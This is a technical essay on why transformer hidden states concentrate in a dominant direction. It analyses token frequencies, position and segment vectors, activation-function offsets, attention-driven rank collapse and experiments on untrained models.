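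For exponent 1 this is 0.013, or one-seventh of the ratio. By Ethayarajh's measure, such embeddings are almost perfectly isotropic, although one direction holds 67 times the energy it would if energy were spread evenly. Random embeddings alone could produce an average cosine of 0.6 only if one token made up at least 60 per cent of the text, so the average of about 0.6 that Ethayarajh found in the middle layers of GPT-2 must have another source.

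The expected cosine is also the mean share, so the average embedding accounts for only 1.3 per cent of the energy, and subtracting it changes little. The variance along the most common token's direction comes mainly from whether a position holds that token. An event with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which here is 0.088 × 0.912 = 0.080. The total falls from 1 to 0.987, so the centred ratio is about 0.081, compared with 0.088 before subtraction. Subtraction would remove a fixed offset shared by all tokens, but here about 9 per cent of the vectors sit at one point, and shifting the origin does not change their distance from the others.

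### Position vectors

Davis and Drusvyatskiy leave position out of their calculation. This does not affect models with rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys inside attention and adds nothing to the hidden state. But GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Before training, these vectors are also random. If they have the same spread as the token embeddings, they contribute half of the energy, and the most common token's share drops from 8.8 to about 4.4 per cent. In general, its share falls by the fraction of the total energy that the position vectors contribute. The position vectors create no comparable direction, because each of the 1,024 positions in a full-length text occurs equally often.

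The original transformer instead used fixed position vectors made of sine and cosine waves. Many of the waves are so slow that they hardly change over 1,024 positions, and the slow cosines stay close to 1, so the average position vector accounts for about 35 per cent of the position vectors' energy. If positions and tokens contribute equally, the mean share is at least 17 per cent, more than Zipf's law alone produces. Subtracting the average removes this offset.

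### Why trained embeddings can be more concentrated

Davis and Drusvyatskiy also tracked the stable rank of the embedded text during the NanoGPT run. They found that the upper bound of 1/*p*max, about 26, is "generally loose", meaning that the stable rank was below it. For random embeddings with exponent 0.86 in 768 dimensions, the calculation above gives a stable rank of about 25, which is close to the bound. Since the token frequencies stayed the same throughout, the extra concentration must come from the embeddings that training produced. Once training has begun, *p*max is therefore no longer a good estimate of the ratio, but it is still a lower limit.

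Even that lower limit depends on the lengths of the embeddings. Bernas and colleagues cite earlier work finding that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings than rare ones. If the most common token's embedding were half as long as the rest, it would have a quarter of the energy per occurrence, and its share would fall from 3.9 to 1 per cent. A trained embedding table could then exceed the bound until RMSNorm evened out the lengths.

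A direction shared by several common tokens could explain why the stable rank was lower than expected, but shorter embeddings for frequent tokens cannot. In the NanoGPT example, the ten most common tokens together fill 13 per cent of the positions. If training gave each pair of them a cosine of 0.5, one direction would hold at least 7.5 per cent of the total energy, and the stable rank would drop from about 26 to 13 or less. The token frequencies, which are unchanged, would still determine how much the shared direction counts, but the lemma doesn't predict that common tokens will share one.

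If many tokens share a direction, it shows up in the average. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024), a paper on correcting embeddings for word frequency, points out that the plain average over the positions of a long text approaches a frequency-weighted average over the vocabulary:

*μ* = Σ*p*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

where *e*ᵢ is the embedding of token *i*. The paper treats this as an approximation for contextual vectors. At the embedding layer it is exact for the text's own token frequencies, if the model adds no position vectors. With random embeddings the terms point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, which is why *μ* holds only 1.3 per cent of the energy. If training gives frequent tokens a common component, that component survives the averaging.

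Cao, Huang and colleagues tracked the average vector through the training of Qwen3-0.6B in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026). Their measure *R* is the length of the average vector divided by the root-mean-square length of the vectors, so *R*² is the mean share. They found that *R* generally grew during training, most clearly in the early and middle layers. They also found that the average vector nearly coincided with the top direction, and the cosine between the two often approached 1.

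Close alignment by itself is weak evidence that training created the shared direction. In random embeddings with exponent 1, the cosine between *μ* and the most common token's embedding is already *p*max/√Σ*p*ᵢ², or 0.78, because that token contributes most to the average. The signs of individual tokens' cosines with *μ* are more informative. With random embeddings, only the few dozen most common tokens reliably have a positive cosine. Rare tokens are almost as likely to have a negative cosine as a positive one, so about a third of all positions should have negative cosines. Cao and colleagues found almost uniformly positive cosines in the last layer of the trained model, and mostly positive ones in the first layer as early as step 10,000. Random embeddings cannot easily produce this pattern. However, Cao and colleagues measured activations inside the layers, where attention and the MLP may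 have added a common component, as even untrained layers can.

The way training could create a common component is easiest to see in models that reuse the embedding table as the output matrix. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) analyses the updates that the table receives as the output matrix. Let *h* be the last hidden state at some position and *q*ᵢ the probability that the model gives to token *i*. Plain gradient descent with step size η adds η(1 − *q*ᵢ)*h* to the vector of the correct next token and subtracts η*q*ᵢ*h* from the vector of every other token. Because the probabilities sum to one, these updates sum to zero, and the unweighted average of the vectors over the vocabulary does not move. Adam, the optimiser that most language models use, divides each token's update by the size of that token's recent gradients. The updates then need not sum to zero, and the paper attributes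 the collective shift of the embeddings to this.

The frequency-weighted average can move even under plain gradient descent. At the start of training, the model gives every token roughly the same probability, 1/*V*, and its hidden state is nearly unrelated to the next token. Averaged over the text, the vector of token *i* then moves by η(*p*ᵢ − 1/*V*) times the average hidden state. Weighting these movements by frequency and adding them up gives

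change in *μ* = η(Σ*p*ᵢ² − 1/*V*) × average hidden state

With equal frequencies the bracket is zero. With exponent 1 it is 0.013, so *μ* drifts towards the average hidden state from the first step. This happens because common tokens move towards that state and rare tokens move away from it. The push fades as the predictions come to match the token frequencies. The NanoGPT model has separate embedding and output matrices, so the push acts on its output matrix and cannot directly explain the loose bound.

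*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that after training, the embeddings of the 100 most common words no longer correlated with their random starting vectors, while those of most rarer words still did. Under Zipf's law, the 100 most common tokens fill nearly half of a text, so the vectors at those positions would have lost the random directions that the theory describes.

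Bernas and colleagues measured how far each embedding was from its own average over the later checkpoints of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. Shorter vectors may account for part of this, because the distances were not scaled by vector length. In two EuroBERT models, which train on masked text with a more balanced mix of languages, the correlations were only −0.2 and 0.1.

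These studies do not establish that frequency itself drives the changes. The most common words are mostly function words such as "the" and "of", which also differ from other words in grammatical role. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* notes that frequency and function correlate too strongly for its data to separate them. A direction shared by common tokens might therefore reflect grammar as much as the number of updates they receive.

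## Theory: what untrained layers add

An untrained MLP pushes hidden states towards a common direction, even if its input vectors share no direction and no token repeats. This happens because of the activation function, which the MLP applies to each number between its two matrices. In many models, this function has a positive average output when its inputs average zero. The MLP therefore adds roughly the same vector to every token's hidden state, and the direction of that vector depends on the random weights, not on the text.

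### The offset after one ReLU layer

ReLU, the activation function of the original transformer, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Suppose its input *u* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The average output and the average squared output are

E[ReLU(*u*)] = σ/√(2π)

E[ReLU(*u*)²] = σ²/2

The second average is σ²/2 because the positive inputs contribute half of the variance and the negative inputs now contribute nothing. Squaring the first average and dividing by the second gives 1/π, or about 0.318.

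An MLP applies ReLU to thousands of numbers, one for each unit. Each number is the product of the input vector and that unit's weights. If the input vectors are normally distributed around the origin, each number is normally distributed with mean 0, and after ReLU its squared mean is 1/π of its mean square. The standard deviation differs between units but cancels in this ratio, so the mean share of the whole layer is also 1/π, whatever the weights. The uncentred ratio is at least the mean share, so the stable rank is at most π. Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove this limit for a finite sample of inputs, with a tolerance that shrinks as the sample grows.

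A second theorem in the same paper covers real text, whose vectors are not normally distributed. In this theorem, the inputs can be any fixed vectors, and the weights are random instead. For a single token, the numbers that enter the units are then independent normal draws with mean 0, so the two averages above apply across units instead of across tokens. As a result, 1/π of the token's energy lies along the direction in which all units have equal outputs. This direction is the same for every token, so it has about 1/π of the energy of any text.

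The expected cosine is again 1/π. For two unrelated inputs, a unit receives two independent numbers, so the average product of its outputs is the product of their averages, σ²/(2π). Dividing this by the average squared output gives 1/π. The second matrix of the MLP roughly preserves angles when its weights are random, so the MLP's output vectors have about the same cosine. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, measured 0.31 after one such layer.

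They also derive what happens when more layers follow. If two inputs have cosine ρ, the outputs of the next random ReLU layer have an expected cosine of

*g*(ρ) = [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ)ρ] / π

If the cosine starts at 0, the formula gives 0.32, 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68 after one to four layers, and 0.90 after twelve. The cosine rises with every layer and approaches 1. These figures describe a plain stack of MLPs, without a transformer's residual connections and normalisation.

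### Tanh, GELU and gated activations

Tanh is an odd function, so reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. When inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, the positive and negative outputs cancel and their average is exactly zero. Two unrelated inputs therefore have an expected cosine of zero after one layer and, by the same argument, after each later layer. Li and colleagues confirmed this with a stack of tanh layers, where the average cosine stayed near zero, while it rose quickly in a ReLU stack with the same random weights.

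They attribute the offset to the asymmetry of the activation function. The relevant property is that the function's outputs do not cancel out. The absolute value has this property even though its graph is mirror-symmetric, and it creates a larger offset than ReLU.

GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU defined as *x*Φ(*x*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below *x*. Near zero it is approximately

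GELU(*x*) ≈ *x*/2 + 0.4*x*²

The first term is odd and averages to zero, so the offset comes from the squared term. For small inputs the squared term is negligible, and GELU behaves almost like multiplication by one half.

The size of GELU's inputs depends on normalisation. GPT-2's embeddings and weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02. LayerNorm rescales the entries of each 768-dimensional vector to a standard deviation of 1, so GELU's inputs have a standard deviation of 0.02 × √768 ≈ 0.55. Without LayerNorm, the embedding entries would keep their standard deviation of 0.02, and GELU's inputs would have a standard deviation of only 0.011. The table shows the size of the effect.

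| Activation function | Standard deviation of inputs | Mean share | Upper limit on stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | any | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| ReLU | any | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| Squared ReLU | any | 0.17 | 6 |
| GELU | 1 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| GELU, with LayerNorm | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.4 |
| GELU, without LayerNorm | 0.011 | 0.00008 | no useful limit |
| Tanh | any | 0 | none |

LayerNorm thus raises GELU's mean share more than a thousandfold. Greater width raises it further. With 2,048 dimensions and the same initial weights, the inputs have a standard deviation of 0.9 and the mean share is 0.17.

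Llama and many other recent models use gated activations such as SwiGLU. A gated unit has two sets of weights and multiplies two numbers:

SiLU(*w*₁ · *x*) × (*w*₂ · *x*)

SiLU is another smooth relative of ReLU, and its average output is positive. But the second factor is positive about as often as it is negative, largely independently of the first, so the product averages close to zero. Each unit keeps a small average proportional to the overlap between its two weight vectors, *w*₁ · *w*₂. Random weight vectors barely overlap in 768 dimensions, so the mean share is only about 0.1 per cent. Davis and Drusvyatskiy compared ReLU and SwiGLU layers on random inputs and found no dominant direction with SwiGLU. The stable rank of the SwiGLU outputs grew in proportion to the width, while with ReLU it stayed near π.

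This result concerns only the offset that the activation function itself creates. If the inputs already have a dominant direction, gating does not necessarily remove it. On real text, if occurrences of a token enter a gated MLP with the same vector, they also leave it identical, so the effect of repeated tokens remains.

### How attention amplifies an offset

In an untrained model the attention weights are nearly uniform, because the scores they are computed from are small. With GPT-2's initial weights and heads of 64 dimensions, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so most attention weights differ from the uniform value by no more than about a third. Naderi, Nait Saada and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, show that under the usual initial scaling the weights become exactly uniform as the heads grow wider, if the input vectors are at right angles to one another.

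To see what uniform averaging does to an offset, take a text of *T* tokens, each with a vector of length 1. Let ρ be the cosine between any two different tokens, whether from the same text or from different texts. The squared length of the text's average vector is

(1/*T*²)[*T* + *T*(*T* − 1)ρ] = ρ + (1 − ρ)/*T*

The first term comes from what the tokens share, and averaging leaves it intact. The second comes from what is particular to each token, and it shrinks as more tokens enter the average. The product of the average vectors of two different texts is just ρ, since every pair then consists of different tokens. The cosine between the two averages is therefore

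ρ / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*T*] = *T*ρ / (*T*ρ + 1 − ρ)

After one ReLU layer, ρ is 1/π and the formula becomes *T*/(*T* + π − 1), which gives 0.98 for 128 tokens. Li and colleagues measured the same value in a simulation. When they replaced the averaging step with a second MLP, the cosine rose only to 0.49.

If ρ is zero, the cosine between texts stays at zero however long they are, so attention alone does not align unrelated texts whose tokens have nothing in common. Unrelated natural texts do have tokens in common, because the same frequent tokens occur everywhere. With 1,024 tokens per text, the formula raises the expected cosine for random embeddings under Zipf's law from 0.013 to 0.93. Experiments that feed an untrained model uniformly random tokens or random vectors will miss this effect, which occurs even without an activation function.

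Averaging cancels much of what differs between token vectors and leaves the length of the shared part unchanged. The shared part therefore makes up more of the result, but the output of attention is shorter than its inputs. In the example with 128 tokens and ρ = 1/π, the average vector has only about a third of the energy of a single token's vector. This limits the effect in a transformer, which adds the attention output to the existing hidden state.

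### From MLP activations to the hidden state

The figure 1/π applies to the post-activations of an MLP, which are the vectors between its two matrices, after the activation function. They are separate from the hidden state.

In the post-activations of a ReLU layer, the offset points in the direction in which all entries are equal. The second MLP matrix maps it to a random direction in the hidden state. LayerNorm subtracts the average entry of each vector, so it would remove the offset if it acted on the post-activations. But it acts on the hidden state, where this subtraction removes only about 1/768 of the offset's energy.

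Residual connections slow down the alignment of hidden states because each layer's output joins a sum that already contains less aligned vectors. Let the hidden states have average energy *E* and expected cosine ρ, and let a layer add an output with energy *F* and expected cosine *r*. Outputs of fresh random weights are nearly at right angles to the existing hidden state, so both the energies and the shared parts simply add up:

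new cosine = (*E*ρ + *Fr*) / (*E* + *F*)

Under the initial weights that Davis and Drusvyatskiy assume, the embedding entries have variance 1 and a ReLU MLP adds an output with variance 0.5. If the embeddings have no shared part and attention adds very little, the cosine after the first MLP is 0.5 × 0.318/1.5, or 0.11, a third of the 0.318 it would be without a residual connection. The hidden state grows with each layer, so each further layer's output makes up a smaller fraction of it and changes the cosine less.

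The residual connections dilute the first offset much less with GPT-2's initial weights, because the embeddings start so small that the first MLP's output has about 13 times their energy. Over twelve layers with GPT-2's dimensions, the formula gives a final cosine between unrelated texts of about 0.24 with MLPs alone and about 0.49 with attention as well, using the energy and expected cosine of each layer's output. Li and colleagues measured 0.25 and 0.46 respectively in untrained models of this kind. An offset from GELU, amplification by attention and dilution by the residual connections therefore account for almost all of the alignment.

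Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove that in an entire untrained transformer, the stable rank of the MLP post-activations is, with high probability, at most 2π in every layer for any text. The factor of 2 allows for random variation. The proof assumes ReLU, RMSNorm, normally distributed initial weights and a width that is large enough for the depth. Under these conditions, one direction holds at least about 16 per cent of the post-activations' energy, regardless of width and text length.

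For the vectors that enter the attention and MLP steps, the limit at layer ℓ is a constant times (1 + ℓ)², except in the first layer, where it is a constant divided by the frequency of the most common token. The quadratic growth comes from worst-case estimates of how unequal the lengths of the hidden states might become, so it does not imply that hidden states spread out with depth. In the GPT-2 calculation, the cosines increase from layer to layer.

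These limits on the hidden state are loose. Even with all tolerances set to zero, the proof bounds the stable rank after the first block only at about 165. One direction then holds at least 0.6 per cent of the energy, compared with 0.13 per cent for an even spread over 768 dimensions. The theorem shows that the concentration does not vanish in wide models, but on its own it cannot explain a dominant-eigenvalue ratio of 0.5 in an untrained transformer.

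### Rank collapse within a single text

The offset from the activation function is the same for all texts. Attention also aligns the hidden states within a text, but in a direction that depends on the text. In the extreme case, known as rank collapse, every position has the same vector, so the matrix of hidden states has rank one.

The attention weights of a text form a *T* × *T* matrix in which each row sums to 1. If all positions hold the same vector, averaging with these weights leaves them unchanged, so the matrix has an eigenvalue of 1 for this pattern. The other eigenvalues describe how differences between positions change. Naderi and colleagues model the untrained attention matrix as a random matrix of positive numbers with normalised rows, and show that its other eigenvalues shrink in proportion to 1/√*T*. With 1,024 tokens, they are at most about 1/16 in the standard case of the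 model. A single attention layer then keeps the common part of the vectors and removes most of the differences.

This gap between the first eigenvalue and the rest makes longer texts collapse further, even in one layer. Naderi and colleagues call this rank collapse in width. To counter it, they propose subtracting 1/*T* from every attention weight, so that each position receives its usual weighted average minus the plain average over the text. This removes the eigenvalue of 1, and they prove that the stable rank of the matrix of products between positions then grows in proportion to *T* instead of falling to 1.

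Each additional layer repeats the process. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) describes a 2021 proof that a stack of attention layers alone approaches rank one doubly exponentially, so the remaining differences shrink by a larger factor at each layer. Residual connections work against this by carrying the original differences forward, but the paper mentions conditions under which they are not enough.

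GPT-type models use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Naderi and colleagues leave this mask out of their random-matrix model, but the mask changes the eigenvalues of the attention matrix. With uniform causal attention, the first position's weight on itself is 1, the second's is 1/2, the third's is 1/3, and so on. These weights lie on the diagonal of the matrix, and all entries above them are zero, so they are the eigenvalues. The second largest is 1/2 for any text length. In the long run, each layer therefore halves the most persistent differences, so they shrink much more slowly than in the model without a mask.

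Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that, with attention alone, token representations still collapse exponentially under a causal mask. The collapse comes from a position that every other position can attend to, directly or through several layers. Under a causal mask this is the first token, and all the others gradually move towards it. Masks that restrict attention to nearby tokens slow the collapse, because information from the first token then needs many layers to reach the end of the text.

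One layer of uniform causal attention already considerably aligns the outputs at neighbouring positions. The outputs at positions *s* and *t*, with *s* before *t*, are both averages that include the first *s* tokens. If the tokens' value vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the outputs is √(*s*/*t*). For positions 500 and 1,000 this is 0.71, even though the inputs had a cosine of zero.

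The first position also keeps the longest output because it averages only one vector. The output at position *i* has 1/*i* as much energy, a pattern that Li and colleagues confirmed in an untrained attention block. Over 1,024 positions, the first one has 13 per cent of the total energy. Its value vector also enters every later average, which brings the energy along its direction to about 22 per cent. Attention alone can thus give a text of entirely different random tokens a strong direction, though residual connections dilute it.

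Theorists disagreed for some time about whether LayerNorm prevents collapse. Wu and colleagues consider only its scaling step, which is the same as RMSNorm, and show that its effect depends on the value matrices. If these only rotate or reflect vectors, the tokens still converge exponentially to a common point. They also construct other value matrices for which many inputs never collapse to rank one. In untrained BERT models, they found that the distance between the tokens and their average fell towards zero with attention alone, but levelled off once they added LayerNorm. This distance also falls when all vectors get shorter without becoming more aligned, and LayerNorm prevents such shrinking, so the experiment does not cleanly separate alignment from length.

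Avoiding rank one is also a weak requirement. The rank counts every direction with any energy, so a set of hidden states can have full rank while one direction holds 90 per cent of the energy. Wu and colleagues note that the full-rank states in their construction lie in a narrow region and are therefore anisotropic.

### What subtracting the average removes

Subtracting the mean removes an offset that all vectors share. Davis and Drusvyatskiy split the energy of random ReLU post-activations into a mean part and a covariance matrix. They prove that the mean part grows in proportion to the width, while the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix stay between two fixed positive numbers. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 units, their formulas give a ratio of about 0.2 per cent after subtraction, down from at least 32 per cent.

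By contrast, subtracting the average barely lowers the ratio that repeated tokens produce in random embeddings when token frequencies follow Zipf's law. The uncentred ratio of an untrained model therefore mixes both effects, while the centred ratio mainly reflects repetition and other differences between positions.

Centring removes the offset completely only if it is the same for every token. ReLU's offset is proportional to the length of the input vector. Normalisation before the MLP makes the lengths equal, which largely keeps the offset the same across tokens. Without normalisation, differences in length would leave variance along the offset's direction after centring.

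The directions that attention creates within a text are harder to remove by centring. If a researcher pools hidden states from many texts and subtracts one overall average, each text's own direction remains as variance between texts, because it differs from that average. Subtracting a separate average for each text removes most of this variance, but the first few positions still differ from later ones. If all texts begin with the same special token, the direction of that token's value vector is common to all of them, and its unusually large contribution at the first position can remain after either kind of centring.

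## Experiments on untrained transformers

An untrained GPT-2-type model predicts some tokens far more often than others, even when all tokens are equally likely in its input. Li and colleagues gave such a model 2,000 texts, with every token drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and recorded which token it predicted after each text. One token came up 58.5 times as often as the most frequent token in 2,000 random guesses. The most frequent token in such a sample typically appears twice, so the model predicted the same token after about 117 texts, or 6 per cent.

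### Favourite tokens

Li and colleagues repeated the test with three models, two random seeds and three text lengths. For each model, the table gives the percentage of texts that produced its most frequently predicted token.

| Model | Seed | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, 12 layers, 768 dimensions | 42 | 2.60 | 4.85 | 5.20 |
| | 43 | 3.00 | 5.25 | 6.75 |
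| GPT-2 type, 24 layers, 2,048 dimensions | 42 | 3.95 | 6.20 | 6.35 |
| | 43 | 5.20 | 7.45 | 10.20 |
| LLaMA type, 12 layers, 768 dimensions | 42 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| | 43 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

In the GPT-2-type models, the preference grows with text length and model size. The larger model (1.2 billion parameters) is both deeper and wider than the small one, so the comparison does not separate the effects of depth and width. Greater width should contribute, since it increases GELU's offset.

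The favourite token depends on the seed. In the larger model, it was token 23062 at all three lengths with seed 42, and token 20694 with seed 43. Both seeds used the same embedding and output matrices, so the change must come from the random weights inside the layers. In the small model with seed 42, the favourite token was different at each length.

Li and colleagues traced the preference to a direction that the final hidden states share. They averaged the normalised final states over 2,000 texts, multiplied this average by the output matrix, and found the highest-scoring token. In 76 of 100 randomly initialised models, this token was the one the model predicted most often. Over 10,000 random texts, some coordinates were also the largest entry of the final hidden state far more often than others. Such a pattern in a trained model is therefore not in itself evidence of learning, and weak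 traces of the initial pattern remain even after training.

### Removing attention or the MLPs

Li and colleagues removed either the attention steps or the MLPs from a 12-layer model to find out which part creates the shared direction. They also replaced the embedding at each position with a new random vector, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the embedding table. No vector occurred twice, so repeated tokens could not contribute to the shared direction. They then compared the final hidden states at the last position of different texts.

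| Version of the model | Average cosine between texts |
|---|---|
| Attention and MLPs | 0.46 |
| MLPs only | 0.25 |
| Attention only | 0.0001 |

The value for attention alone does not differ significantly from zero. In the MLP-only model and the full model, the cosine rose from the first layer on. From the second layer on, it was higher in the full model, as expected if attention only amplifies a direction that an MLP has created.

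The uncentred ratio of the full model is thus at least 0.46 for vectors rescaled to equal length. Li and colleagues do not report the eigenvalues needed to calculate the centred ratio.

A cosine of 0.46 is large enough to explain the favourite tokens. Each token's score is the product of the hidden state and a random output vector, so the scores are roughly normally distributed. The highest of 50,000 such scores lies about 4.2 standard deviations above the average. The shared part of the hidden state makes up √0.46, or 0.68, of its length, and adds about 2.9 standard deviations to the favourite token's score. For that token to score highest, the part that differs between texts must add the remaining 1.3 or so, which happens in roughly 4 per cent of texts. Li and colleagues measured 5 to 7 per cent in the small model with texts of 1,024 tokens.

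Attention alone also aligns hidden states, but only within a text. Li and colleagues passed texts of 16 or 512 random vectors through twelve attention blocks and found that the cosines between positions rose towards 1. Their approximation for *L* layers and *T* tokens is

average cosine within a text ≈ 1 − (1/*L*²)(1 − 1/*T*)

For 512 tokens, the formula gives an alignment of 0.89 after three layers and 0.99 after twelve. The measured curves nearly match those for plain averaging over earlier positions. Plain averaging has no residual connection, so the formula overstates the alignment in a complete transformer.

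An attention-only model can therefore look extremely anisotropic when the dominant-eigenvalue ratio is computed on one text at a time. Across thousands of pooled texts, the texts' directions spread over the whole space and no single one dominates.

### Do gated activations explain the LLaMA result?

The LLaMA-type model has the same depth, width and initialisation scheme as the small GPT-2-type model, but its preference for particular tokens is far weaker. The reported significance levels imply that Li and colleagues used 10,000 texts for this model and 2,000 for the others. In 10,000 random draws from its vocabulary of 32,000, the most frequent token typically appears four or five times. The model's most frequently predicted token appeared six to nine times. By chance, some token would appear at least six times in only about 3 per cent of such tests, and at least nine times in about two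 per million. The preference is therefore statistically significant in all six tests, but small, consistent with an average cosine between texts of perhaps 0.01 to 0.03.

The most likely cause is the activation function. A GELU layer with these initial weights has a mean share of about 11 per cent, and a gated SwiGLU layer about 0.1 per cent. The other differences between the models should matter little:

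- **Normalisation.** The LLaMA-type model uses RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, which makes hardly any difference to a random shared direction.
- **Output matrix.** The GPT-2-type model reuses its embedding table as the output matrix, while the LLaMA-type model has a separate one. A shared direction should produce a favourite token with either, because both matrices are random.
- **Vocabulary.** With 32,000 tokens instead of 50,000, the highest score is only slightly lower.
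- **MLP width.** The LLaMA-type model has fewer MLP units, which makes the MLP's output smaller but does not change its mean share.

This argument rests on theory, because Li and colleagues changed all these features at once. A direct test would put SwiGLU into the GPT-2-type model and GELU into the LLaMA-type model, and change nothing else. If gating is responsible, the strong preference should then appear in the LLaMA-type model instead of the GPT-2-type model.

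### Untrained models on natural text

Random inputs isolate the effect of the architecture, but they cannot show how it combines with the token frequencies of real text. Wu and colleagues ran three 128-token Wikipedia excerpts through randomly initialised transformers and computed all the singular values of the hidden states at every layer, separately for each excerpt. The hidden states had full rank, but one component was usually much stronger than the rest. Wu and colleagues show this in plots but give no ratios.

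Sampling noise is unlikely to explain such a gap. For 128 independent vectors in 768 dimensions with equal variance in every direction, the top direction would hold only about 1.6 per cent of the energy, and the next few would hold nearly as much. However, repeated tokens, the activation function and attention could contribute to the dominant component. Wu and colleagues did not subtract the average, and they analysed each excerpt on its own, so the component may also be specific to that excerpt.

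BERT models have a further source of alignment. Wu and colleagues found no negative cosines between tokens in the initial embeddings of untrained BERT and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Both models add three vectors at each position: one for the token, one for its position and one for the segment, which marks whether the position belongs to the first or second passage of the input. If the input is a single passage, every position gets the same segment vector. With equal spreads at initialisation, this shared vector contributes a third of the sum's expected squared length, so the expected cosine is about 0.33. In 768 dimensions, chance variation is too small to make any cosine negative. The dominant component in an untrained BERT may therefore have little to do with token frequencies or activation functions.

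The same effect appears to enter a formula by Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Get Stable*, a theory of how signals pass through untrained transformers. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens that follow Zipf's law, they estimate the correlation between the input vectors at two positions in a text as

π² / (18 (ln *V*)²) + 2/9

With 30,000 tokens, the first term is 0.005 and the second is 0.222. Only the first term depends on the vocabulary, although Kedia and colleagues attribute the input correlation to repeated tokens. The first term is a third of the expected cosine for Zipfian tokens, as expected if token vectors hold a third of the energy. The second term matches what segment vectors would contribute if each input consisted of two passages divided at a random point. Two positions would then fall in the same passage with probability 2/3, and a third of 2/3 is 2/9. On this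 reading, segment vectors create over 40 times as much initial correlation as repeated tokens.

Kedia and colleagues then follow the correlation through the layers. If two positions enter a ReLU MLP with correlation *r*, and there is no dropout, they leave it with

1/π + *r*/2 + (1/2 − 1/π)*r*²

This is 1/π for *r* = 0 and 0.44 for *r* = 0.227, the sum of the two terms above. In simulations with real and synthetic data, nearly all their formulas for single components and blocks had a 99th-percentile error of at most 10 per cent. For entire models on real text, they checked the sizes of the vectors and gradients and found a median error of 5.2 per cent. Checking sizes is a weaker test of the predicted directions.

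The same paper also describes how the tokens of a text can become nearly identical after only 12 untrained layers, and shows that dropout prevents this. Dropout sets a random fraction of the numbers to zero during training. At a rate of 10 per cent, the correlation after an attention block cannot exceed 0.9, and an MLP lowers any correlation above about 0.65. An untrained model's hidden states will therefore look less concentrated with dropout on than with it off, the usual setting for analysing them. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022), an earlier analysis of untrained transformers, also compares tokens of the same sequence, so neither paper's correlations show whether different texts share a direction.

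### A common offset in a single block

Godey and colleagues tested what one untrained transformer block does to vectors that already share a direction. They drew 16 sequences of 512 vectors uniformly from an untrained embedding table, added the same random vector to all of them, and passed them through one block with BERT's initialisation. They repeated this with added vectors of increasing norm. The average cosine was slightly higher after the block than before it at every norm.

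The block also had a stable point, a length of the added vector at which the outputs were on average as long as the inputs. This length was of the same order of magnitude as the lengths of the average hidden states in the layers of a trained BERT. Godey and colleagues suggest that a model's hidden states may stabilise near this length, but they do not test this.

As the added vector got longer, attention became less uniform. The added vector makes all queries longer in a common direction, so the differences between keys along that direction count for more. Softmax does not cancel these differences, as it would a constant added to every attention score. The effect was small when the added vector was short. It should also be limited in GPT-2 and Llama, which normalise the hidden state before attention, whereas BERT normalises it afterwards.

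Godey and colleagues added the offset manually, so the experiment shows that a block preserves and slightly strengthens a shared direction, but not where that direction comes from in a complete model. They state that their evidence is correlational and does not identify the causes of anisotropy.

### Comparison of the designs

| Experiment | Token frequencies | Activation | Attention | Depth | Measure |
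|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, favourite tokens | uniform | GELU or SwiGLU | causal | 12 or 24 layers | share of predictions |
| Li and colleagues, ablation | none: new vectors at every position | GELU | causal, or removed | 12 layers | cosine between texts, uncentred |
| Wu and colleagues, singular values | natural | each model's own | each model's own | each model's own | spectrum of one text, uncentred |
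| Kedia and colleagues | natural or synthetic | mainly ReLU | near-uniform | up to 768 layers | correlation within a text, uncentred |
| Godey and colleagues, single block | uniform, plus an added vector | GELU | bidirectional | 1 block | average cosine, uncentred |

None of these experiments varies token frequencies while keeping the model the same. Subtracting Li and colleagues' results from Wu and colleagues' would not give the effect of frequencies, because the models, text lengths and measures all differ. None reports a centred ratio either. The experiments show that untrained transformers often have a strong common direction, but they provide little information about how hidden states vary around it.

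The results also depend on the scale of the initial weights. Li and colleagues use small query and key weights, which make attention almost uniform. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) calculates how the average cosine after an attention layer depends on the variance of these weights. Below a critical value, the layer maps all tokens of a text to a single direction. Above it, the outcome depends on the variance and the tokens' initial similarity. A trained model may have much larger query and key weights than its untrained counterpart, so a difference between the two could come partly from weight size rather than learned structure.

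### An experiment that would separate the sources

No published study appears to have compared natural, shuffled and uniform tokens in both trained and untrained versions of the same model. Two studies cover parts of this comparison.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) compares fully trained models with models in which only the embedding and output matrices are trained and the layers stay random. On language modelling and memorisation, hidden states were concentrated in far fewer directions in the models with random layers than in the fully trained ones. In language modelling, ten principal components held more than 30 per cent of the variance. Repeated tokens alone could account for much of this, since the top ten directions of random embeddings hold about a quarter of the energy when token frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent 1. The comparison still shows that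 training the layers can reduce concentration as well as increase it.

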